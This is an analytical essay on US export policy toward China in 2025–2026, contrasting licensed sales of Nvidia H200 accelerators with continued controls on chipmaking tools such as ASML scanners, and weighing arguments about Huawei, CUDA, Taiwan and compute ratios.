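# Selling AI chips to China while withholding the tools to make them

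## Finished chips, chipmaking tools and the rules on each

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of accelerators and chipmaking tools, both of which China wants for artificial intelligence. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend, are finished chips for training and running AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on both, and has said they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them.

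In December 2025, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, while the controls on chipmaking tools stayed in place. The result comes close to a partial bargain, in which China may buy accelerators but not the equipment to produce them. That would leave China with buyer status, meaning it could use foreign accelerators but not make equivalents. Beijing has long wanted more than this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese government set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Reaching that goal would give China producer autonomy, the ability to make competitive accelerators without foreign tools or permission.

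### How an accelerator comes to exist

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers design a processor with specialised software and send the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints it onto silicon wafers in Taiwan. The processor is of little use for large AI models without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data. Three firms supply nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the processor and memory side by side in one package. Nvidia then sells the chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains.

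TSMC and the memory makers depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the machines that lay down thin films and etch them away, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. The Dutch, American and Japanese governments can therefore block access to most of the advanced equipment market if they act together.

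Lithography sets how small a circuit can be. A scanner shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ is a process factor with a physical minimum of 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, so they cannot print a half-pitch below about 36 nanometres in a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, use 13.5-nanometre light, and with an NA of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres. Factories work somewhat above both limits.

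The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre process (a trade label that matches no actual dimension) has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, which is too fine to print with one DUV exposure. A factory without EUV can still make it by multiple patterning, either exposing the same layer several times with offset masks or growing thin films on the sides of printed lines and using the films as a finer pattern. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV scanners. But each extra exposure uses scanner time that could have gone to another wafer, and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Misalignment lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Multiple patterning also requires many more rounds of deposition and etching, so a country without EUV needs more of the American and Japanese machines for those steps.

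The main difference between selling AI chips and selling chipmaking tools is that a chip adds a fixed amount of compute, while tools let the buyer keep making more chips. Compute here means total AI processing capacity, the number of chips weighted by their performance. US regulators measure that performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. An H200 scores about 16,000, so an order for 100,000 of them adds about 1.6 billion TPP. As a hypothetical comparison, suppose imported tools let a Chinese factory make the equivalent of 10,000 H200s a month. The factory would match that order in ten months and produce six times as much in five years, and its engineers would gain experience along the way.

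That comparison slightly understates the chip's importance. No single machine can make accelerators. A factory needs hundreds of machines of many kinds, plus spare parts and visits from the makers' technicians for as long as it runs, so a toolmaker's government keeps some control after the sale. A seller of accelerators can refuse the next order, but the chips already in the data centre will keep working.

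### Two histories of control

| | Chipmaking tools | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China lapse | |
| 2022 | October: the US restricts tools for advanced chips | October: the US sets performance thresholds that catch Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| 2023 | July and September: Japanese and Dutch licence rules take effect; October: the US extends its own list | October: the US rewrites the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800 |
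| 2024 | September: the Dutch widen their DUV controls; December: the US adds more tools, HBM and foreign-made equipment | |
| 2025 | September: the US ends the standing permission for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, from 31 December | April: the US stops sales of the H20; July and August: it allows them again; December: Trump approves the H200 |
| 2026 | | January: the H200 rule; November: the rule on remote use |

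The first tool control blocked a single machine, an EUV scanner that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had ordered from ASML. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let the export licence expire, and ASML never delivered the scanner. The American rules of October 2022 went much further, but Japanese and Dutch firms could still sell what American firms could not. The Congressional Research Service records that Washington negotiated with both governments. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more capable DUV scanners, and it added two older models a year later. Between those two Dutch measures, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lengthened the American list, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a legal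 commentary, interpreted as an attempt at parity with the two allies.

The controls added in December 2024 relied on the foreign direct product rule, by which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that claim to foreign chipmaking tools. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that a single American-origin chip in a machine is enough to bring it under the rule, and concludes that the rule covers virtually every such machine in the world. That may be right as a matter of jurisdiction, but BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments run their own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press them to go further.

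HBM is a finished product, but the December 2024 rule treats it as a component. An H200 already has HBM in its package. HBM sold separately would go into Chinese accelerators, and some experts whom the Congressional Research Service cites regard it as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend. A government that wants to sell chips but withhold the means of making them therefore has reason to treat separately sold HBM like chipmaking tools.

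US controls have so far withheld the best chipmaking tools from everyone in China, and many of the others from named firms. China can still buy equipment for older kinds of chip, and some advanced equipment under licence. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of September 2025, ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was not on the Entity List (the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods) and could buy American machines.

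Controls on accelerators have changed more erratically, partly because Nvidia redesigned its products after each rule. The 2022 thresholds combined processing power with the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia cut the link speed on two chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a test and relied on TPP and performance density, which relates processing power to the area of the chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, a combination that suits running a trained model better than training one.

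In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped the sales. By August the administration had approved the sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200, and AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026).

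### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The Commerce Department put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which meant refusing them unless the applicant could show good reason otherwise. They now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 16,000 TPP, qualifies. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, does not, and the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell advanced Blackwell chips in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The rule's limits are fixed, though some proposals would replace them with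 a sliding scale that lets the performance of exported chips rise over time.

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- The chips' total processing power sold to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of what the exporter has shipped of the same model to customers in the United States for use there, counting from the model's launch.
- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
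- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment, on US territory, to confirm the chips' stated performance.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and the buyer screens its own customers so that barred parties cannot reach the chips remotely.
- The exporter has told the department how the buyer will guard the chips, and which remote users in China and seven other places will have access.

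The cap has a consequence that is easy to miss. It applies model by model, so the Chinese allowance for the H200 grows only while Americans go on buying H200s. As they move to newer generations, it levels off. (In the rule's preamble the department states the cap in units shipped, and in the regulation in TPP. For one model with unchanged specifications these come to the same thing.)

The 25 per cent charge is a separate import tariff on chips with the same performance thresholds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government imposed it in parallel. An import tariff can apply to chips bound for China because they must pass through the United States first. The lenient review covers only exports from the United States, and the tests must happen there, so an H200 from Taiwan enters the United States, incurs the tariff, goes to the laboratory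 and then leaves for China. This detour may have a legal purpose. When the government took 15 per cent of H20 sales, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute bars the department from charging for licences.

Buyer checks are the weakest of the conditions, since they rest largely on what Chinese companies tell their supplier. For example, a cloud company that rents out H200s must not give the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the model) to a user it has not disclosed, unless the department agrees. American officials would probably struggle to detect a breach. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China at all. From December 2025 through May 2026 it approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according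 to figures from a congressional committee in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which the Pentagon lists as having Chinese military backing, though that list does not in itself forbid such sales. A more awkward finding for the rule's defenders, from Reuters in the same article, is that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, when it was already on a US export blacklist.

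An approval also does not guarantee delivery. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how China decides case by case which H200s may enter. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times reported that the company gave no reason.

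### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company could also rent computing power instead of buying chips. American rules governed where a chip went and who bought it, and the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Engineers in Shenzhen could train a model on an Nvidia server located lawfully in Malaysia.

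BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Under its main test, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing (about 750 H200s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Operators cannot avoid the test by splitting the capacity among linked sites. Computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, which rank products or content for users, is exempt if the operator files a report. The department now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American companies in the first five and for preapproved entities in the Emirates.

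Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Officials will review applications case by case and are taking comments until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the terms may still change. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department earlier backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

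This rule makes the offer to China narrower than the January policy alone would suggest. A Chinese firm may ask to buy H200s for use in China, but the Chinese government may block their import. Renting more than 12 million TPP of the same chips abroad now requires American permission too.

### A licensing policy is not a bargain

The January rule is a unilateral licensing policy. All its duties fall on exporters or, through them, on buyers. It places no obligations on the Chinese state and commits Washington to nothing towards China. Officials may refuse any application. They may also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends the lenient review for exporters using that laboratory until they find another. The department issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, as the law permits, and could revise it in the same way. Such changes can happen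 fast, as Chinese buyers saw in 2025 when the H20 went from legal to unobtainable and back within about four months.

A private understanding with China may lie behind the policy. Trump changed course after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Financial Express (2026). But the rule contains no Chinese commitment, and in December Trump asked instead for money for the US government. China's import limits would also be odd if Beijing had promised to buy. The closest thing to a negotiation on record went through Nvidia, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to comment on the draft licence conditions. The Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who had given Nvidia the draft, then asked Nvidia's lawyer to join a call with US agencies and summarise what the Chinese companies wanted. Khaleej Times could not establish whether the department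 adopted any of their changes, and as companies they cannot commit Beijing to anything.

The United States and China have traded concessions over chip controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chip-design software going to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. Each side made a specific concession that the other could verify. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected to such deals on principle, saying the United States had previously refused to trade national-security decisions for commercial concessions.

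A full bargain over accelerators would need such commitments from both sides. The obvious one for Washington is a supply assurance, meaning a promise, reserve or contract intended to persuade a buyer that it will not lose access for political reasons. It would have to state quantities and how many years it would last, and probably how the permitted performance would rise. China might accept limits on its production of accelerators or its efforts to obtain restricted tools, and let inspectors see where the imported chips were running. Both sides would need to know in advance what would happen after a breach. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to take part, because Washington cannot by itself guarantee that ASML and Tokyo Electron will keep withholding their machines.

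## The case for selling chips and withholding tools

In February 2025, almost a year before the January rule, the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed a bolder version of the same combination. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he argued that the United States should let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and order chips of their own design from TSMC. He included Huawei, which Trump had cut off from TSMC in 2020. At the same time, Washington would close the loopholes in its tool controls, "cutting SMIC and China's other foundries off at the knees". (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) He suggested offering the chips as part of a broader agreement with China, which would be closer to a real bargain than the licensing policy that followed.

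Thompson called some of his own ideas "downright dangerous" and accepted that selling the chips would "unleash China in terms of AI". But he argued that DeepSeek had already built excellent models under the controls, which made him doubt that Washington could cut China off from AI at all. He also accepted that tighter tool controls might lead China to develop its own toolmakers, which would take sales and research money from Western ones. A few days later he conceded, in a line that Daman Rangoola included in Stratechery's weekly round-up, that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake". By December he was firmer, and Stratechery endorsed the H200 decision as a return to longstanding American policy.

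### What officials and Nvidia have said

The Trump administration has been less generous with chips than Thompson proposed, and vaguer about tools. In July 2025, as the administration prepared to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. According to Quartz, he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying, and to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

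Lutnick was talking about chips, while David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defended both halves of the policy. He said the government should not "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a weaker product, as Wccftech reported. He also called the restriction on EUV scanners the "single most important export control" on semiconductors, in a post that Reuters' Rami Ayyub reported, and said it had to continue. But China has never had an EUV scanner. The harder decisions are about DUV scanners and the etching and deposition machines that Chinese factories already use, which Sacks's post did not mention.

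The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new measures to close gaps in the tool controls. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the plan, described those gaps in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. Tokyo Electron could sell Chinese firms machines much like those that American companies were barred from selling them. The Dutch still allowed some DUV scanners to go to Chinese factories for older chips, and the buyers stockpiled them or moved them to advanced production lines. The controls often did not cover parts for chipmaking machines. Ball complained that the United States had tried to deny China advanced chips while failing to deny it "the machines that make the machines". He did not address the merits of the chip controls, though he warned that they threatened the global base of developers on which Nvidia and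 AMD rely.

The government has been slow to act on that part of the plan. David Feith wrote in a Hudson Institute paper of June 2026 that its promises on tools remained unfulfilled. A month later, in written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler cited enforcement, including a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment (Kessler 2026). Rep. Young Kim raised the unfinished work of aligning allied tool controls with American ones (Office of Rep. Young Kim 2026). On chips, Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). So by mid-2026 few H200s had been exported to China, and the administration had not yet closed the gaps in its tool controls. In late November the White House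 economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that chip controls would tighten if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the most developed argument for selling chips, and he has the most obvious interest in it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said the H20 ban had made Nvidia write off $5.5 billion and walk away from $15 billion in sales. Thompson, the interviewer, said that limiting chip sales while selling China chipmaking equipment was "precisely backwards", and added that equipment was easier to track. Huang replied that Nvidia had had to work hard to build a presence in Washington, but he did not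 address the point about tools.

He also told Thompson in that interview that holding other people back "just spurs them to be even greater". If that is true of chips, it should also be true of lithography machines, which weakens the case for tool controls. A defender of the partial bargain has to argue that the machines are much harder to copy than chips. Thompson suggests something similar in his essay, where he expected SMIC to get no further than its 7-nanometre process until a Chinese company could build an EUV scanner.

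### Huawei's revenue

The commercial argument is that if American firms cannot sell chips in China, most of the money goes to Huawei and smaller Chinese designers, and Huawei can spend it on its next chip. Large orders also spread the cost of each design over more units and expose faults that engineers can fix. Once Huawei has a cheap, reliable product at home, it can sell it abroad. When a Chinese company buys an H200, the money goes to Nvidia instead. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that Nvidia can spend that money on research to stay ahead. ITIF therefore opposed the US government's cut of the proceeds, arguing that the United States should not charge its chipmakers fees while China spends tens of billions more on its own.

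This assumes that Nvidia's sales take orders away from Huawei. They may not, if Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips (the US government's figure) to about 800,000, while Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. With a shortage that large, an imported chip adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei, though it may reduce Huawei's power to charge high prices. The tool controls make a shortage more likely by limiting what Huawei can produce. The two halves of the policy therefore work against each other here, because the better the tool controls work, the fewer sales Nvidia can take from Huawei.

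Supporters can reply that they are worried about later years. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note, describes the administration's reasoning that a fixed limit on American chips hands the Chinese market to Huawei once Huawei can match or beat that limit. On this reasoning, selling now would keep Nvidia in the market, with customers and contracts, when that happens. How far imports have displaced Chinese chips is a separate, empirical question.

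### Nvidia's software

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that is about 20 years old and includes a large collection of code Nvidia has written for particular jobs. A company that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt its programs to Huawei's own framework, CANN, which is much less mature. ITIF argues that switching causes expensive delays, and that developers who have done it once may not want to switch back. So a ban on chips could do Nvidia damage that lifting the ban would not repair.

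Huang says that the more Nvidia chips are in use, the more developers write for them, which makes the chips more useful and so sells more of them. He told Thompson that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that without American competition they would build up a rival platform, which would then spread to other countries. Chinese companies also release many open models, which anyone can download and run. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang added that if these companies develop their models on American chips, businesses in Southeast Asia and Europe that adopt the models can readily run them on American chips too. In December 2026, when House members were questioning him about Nvidia's compliance with export rules, he was still warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes'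 *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

There is some evidence that switching is hard. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips at the government's urging and failed because of persistent technical problems. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited the report in a letter to Lutnick.

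Rhodium Group doubts that the hold will last. Huawei is reportedly working on translation software that would let programs written for CUDA run on Ascend chips. It took a similar approach with its phone operating system, HarmonyOS, which ran Android apps for years while developers wrote native ones. In 2024 Huawei launched a version with no Android in it. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips for their immediate needs and keep investing in Huawei's software as insurance against the next ban. Lutnick's "addicted" remark probably encouraged them. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* reported that Chinese leaders found it insulting and that China stepped up its move away from foreign chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that by December 2025 even Sacks said China was rejecting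 American chips.

### Taiwan

Thompson's main reason for selling chips is to discourage China from invading Taiwan, and has little to do with Nvidia's market share. TSMC makes the world's best chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war would probably destroy them. As long as China needs TSMC, an invasion would mean losing access to chips it badly wants.

Thompson argues that the chip bans have weakened that deterrent by pushing China towards SMIC and Huawei. The American AI industry has come to depend completely on TSMC, so losing TSMC would now hurt the United States more than it used to, and China less. Selling chips to China would restore its dependence, as would letting Huawei use TSMC. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei illicitly got Ascend processors from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms, which suggests that Huawei would like to use it. Tool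 controls also support the deterrent, since a China with good factories of its own would have less to lose in Taiwan.

He also worries about the timing of a Chinese attack. China's military and economic position has been improving relative to America's, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. But if the United States were about to develop AI of real military value using chips from Taiwan, and China had no access to those chips, Beijing might decide to attack sooner.

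I find no sign of this in the administration's public case, and its policy does little to bring it about, since Huawei still may not use TSMC and China still can't buy Nvidia's best chips. The deterrent would also be weaker than Thompson suggests, because the chips China has already bought would keep working through a war and only future deliveries would be at risk. Rhodium also points out that Washington has been trying to move chipmaking from Taiwan to the United States. If that succeeds, China's purchases will depend less on Taiwan, and Rhodium thinks Beijing might respond by putting more pressure on the island.

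Thompson's plan and the administration's also conflict over Huawei. He would let Huawei buy the world's best manufacturing from TSMC, which he admits would be a serious threat to Nvidia. To counter it, he would sell Nvidia's best chips to Huawei's potential customers. The administration wants to deprive Huawei of business, so it could hardly let Huawei use TSMC.

### Why the tool controls would stay

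All of these arguments depend on China remaining unable to make equivalent chips. If it could make them, it would have no need to keep buying American ones, and Washington would lose both the revenue and China's dependence. Ball told the subcommittee that China used ASML's DUV machines for every advanced AI chip it made and for its high-bandwidth memory. He expected that once China caught up, it would try to drive American chip companies out of business with subsidised exports. Opponents of chip sales agree that withholding the tools is important. Chris McGuire told the same hearing in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that tool controls were the most decisive leverage the United States had in its technology competition with China.

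Rhodium Group calls the tool controls "foundational". They are meant to hold back China's own chip production, and they can only do that if they stay in place for years. Rhodium contrasts them with "transactional" controls, which a government imposes to trade away later. Its clearest example of a transactional control is the short-lived licensing requirement on chip-design software in 2025.

Chip controls are harder to classify as transactional or foundational. The H20 ban came on 9 April 2025, the day Washington raised tariffs on China to 125 per cent. In July, after reversing the ban, officials said for the first time that it had been a bargaining chip all along. Lutnick linked the reversal to rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that no such trade would happen. A partial bargain works only if chip controls are transactional, tool controls are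 foundational, and China believes that the tool controls are not for sale. The episode over design software makes that harder to believe, because design software is a tool for making chips. Rhodium expected Beijing to press for more concessions now that the United States had made one.

A company in Nvidia's position benefits both from selling chips to China and from withholding the tools. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so restrictions on SMIC's machines don't hurt Nvidia. SMIC makes Huawei's chips, and each additional scanner it gets lets Huawei sell more of them in competition with Nvidia. Rhodium concludes that Nvidia would want the tool controls to stay, whatever Huang says about them. Toolmakers have the opposite interest because Chinese factories are their customers. They have long argued that the controls only speed up Chinese competitors such as Naura and AMEC.

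### How good and how many

The case for selling chips leaves open which chips to sell. The Biden administration used fixed performance limits to keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Rhodium Group calls this approach "freeze-in-place". The alternative is a sliding scale, and what makes the limit rise matters a great deal.

Lutnick's "fourth best" rule ties the limit to American progress, so each new Nvidia generation lets China buy a better chip even if Huawei's have not improved. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) object to this in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They take the administration's decision to export as given and ask how to limit the damage. They would allow only chips that match what China already makes in volume, and they exclude prototypes so that Huawei cannot raise the limit with a handful of advanced chips.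 That test would rule out the H200, which on their figures has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. They expect the gap between Nvidia and Huawei to widen.

Moolenaar's August 2025 letter to Lutnick proposed something similar. American companies could sell chips that were at most marginally better than the best China produces at commercial scale. BIS would judge this on processing power, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips.

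Rhodium points out that tying the limit to Chinese chips has a drawback: it gives Beijing another reason to support its chipmakers, since each advance at home also allows better imports. A limit tied to American chips avoids this incentive, but it lets China import better chips as American ones improve, even if its own do not.

The number of chips sold may matter more than how good they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued soon after Trump's announcement that selling China millions of H200s could upend the AI race, while small shipments used as leverage would have much less effect. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times China's compute, and they would let sales reduce that ratio to about 8 or 9 to 1. They argue that a country with more compute can do more research and serve more customers, and that its government has more say in how the world uses AI.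 Moolenaar would limit China to 10 per cent of the American total, a ratio of 10 to 1, counting both the chips it makes and the chips it buys.

The arithmetic is simple. If the American stock is U, the Chinese stock is C and the lowest acceptable ratio is R, then

maximum sales = U / R − C

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. A limit of 8 to 1 allows China 100 / 8 = 12.5 units, so American companies can sell it 2.5. At 9 to 1 they can sell about 1.1, and under Moolenaar's rule they can sell nothing. If neither country's stock grows after those sales, American companies can't sell any more.

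Now let the American stock grow to 150 over a year. China may have 18.75 units at 8 to 1, or 15 at 10 to 1. How much of that it can import depends on how much it makes for itself:

| American stock | Chinese stock before imports | Sales allowed at 8 to 1 | Sales allowed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (no new production) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 150 | 12 (China makes 2) | 6.75 | 3 |
| 150 | 15 (China makes 5) | 3.75 | 0 |
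| 150 | 20 (China makes 10) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the ratio falls to 7.5 to 1 even without any sales. Only tool controls can prevent that decline, because a cap on exports has no effect on Chinese factories. Moolenaar's letter relies on tool controls explicitly, saying that the American advantage will grow as long as they keep holding China back. Phillips-Robins and Tan make no recommendation about tools, but their ratio depends on the controls just as much.

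The example assumes that the exported chips are made in addition to those American companies buy. If Nvidia's suppliers are working at full capacity, each chip sold to China is one an American company would have bought. The second row's 6.75 units then fall to 6, because each sale to China lowers the American stock as well as raising the Chinese one.

The January rule is far looser than either proposal. If all 50 new American units were a single model that China was also allowed to buy, the 50 per cent cap would let China import 25 units. Added to the 12 it already had, these would bring the ratio down to about 4 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the rule could permit as many as 2 million H200s, and call its limit probably too generous.

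Their own rule would be hard to apply, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows precisely how many chips China has. Officials would have to estimate how many chips Chinese factories produce, how many smugglers bring in and how long chips last. Allowed sales would vary widely even within the range they give for today's ratio. If America had 100 units and sales were allowed until the ratio fell to 8 to 1, a starting ratio of 12 to 1 would leave room for about 4.2 units of sales, but 9 to 1 would leave room for only 1.4. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies make an estimate every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to this, and note that a wrong figure would affect a whole year of orders for chips that stay in use for several more.

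A ratio would also make China's allowance depend on how fast Americans build data centres. If construction slowed, sales could stop through no fault of the buyer, so a ratio is a poor way to assure supply. Moolenaar would restrict the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad to the same quality of chip that China may buy, but he would not count it towards the 10 per cent.

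## The case for withholding both, and the case for loosening both

Moolenaar's rule would leave little room for chip sales, and others would not sell China anything like an H200. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington both to withhold the chips and to tighten the tool controls. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, defends both kinds of control. In *America's chip export controls are working* (Asia Times, 2026), he recalled warning, before Trump took office, that dropping them would be the clearest sign of a sell-out to China.

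On the other side, ASML and the Dutch government oppose new limits on tools, while Nvidia has long opposed limits on chips. They seldom make each other's case. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) saw very little debate in the United States about the tool controls and thought the whole argument was about chips. He was writing in April 2026, the same month that members of Congress introduced a bill that has since put the US and Dutch governments at odds over tools.

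### Making a shortage, then relieving it

Leaving aside smuggling and rented servers, China can add compute either by making accelerators or by importing them. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that the US government influences both. Tool controls reduce the number of accelerators China makes, but each chip sale increases the number it imports and so offsets some of the effect of the controls.

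Suppose the tool controls reduce Chinese factories' output by the equivalent of 500,000 H200s a year, and Washington then licenses the export of 500,000 H200s to China. China ends the year with as much compute as it would have had with no tool controls and no Nvidia sales. But Nvidia has earned money from the sales, and Washington can refuse next year's order. Supporters of the partial bargain think these differences justify the policy, while McGuire and Smith care more about China's total compute.

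Smith argues that people are debating chip sales only because the tool controls have worked so well. If SMIC could make everything Chinese AI companies need, few of them would be asking for H200s. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that the controls are having the effect Washington wanted when Chinese developers have to use inferior chips or rent servers abroad, and that selling H200s undoes this effect. McGuire said in his 2025 testimony that the United States can regulate chip exports only for as long as China cannot make the chips itself. Thompson starts from the same premise but favours selling China the chips.

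Huang replies that China is not short of compute. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China could make up for slower chips by wiring more of them together, and that the compute behind Mythos, an Anthropic model with reportedly superior hacking abilities, was abundant there. Smith asks why AI companies then pay so much for Nvidia's chips, which earn the company up to $120 billion a year in profit. Huang also said in the interview that Chinese researchers write clever algorithms because they are "limited in compute", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that compute is abundant. China may still be able to get a long way with large numbers of worse chips if it pays more for them and for the electricity. But it would have to make those chips, and that depends on the tools.

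McGuire opposes selling the H200 to China because he sees compute as the one clear American advantage. At a briefing on 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's announcement, he said that China was level or ahead in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. He also said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China, according to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He was probably comparing it with the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could then buy. Phillips-Robins and Tan's figures show that the H200's lead over Huawei's best chip is far smaller. His case is stronger on the number of chips, because by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved more chips for China than the highest estimate of Huawei's total output in 2025.

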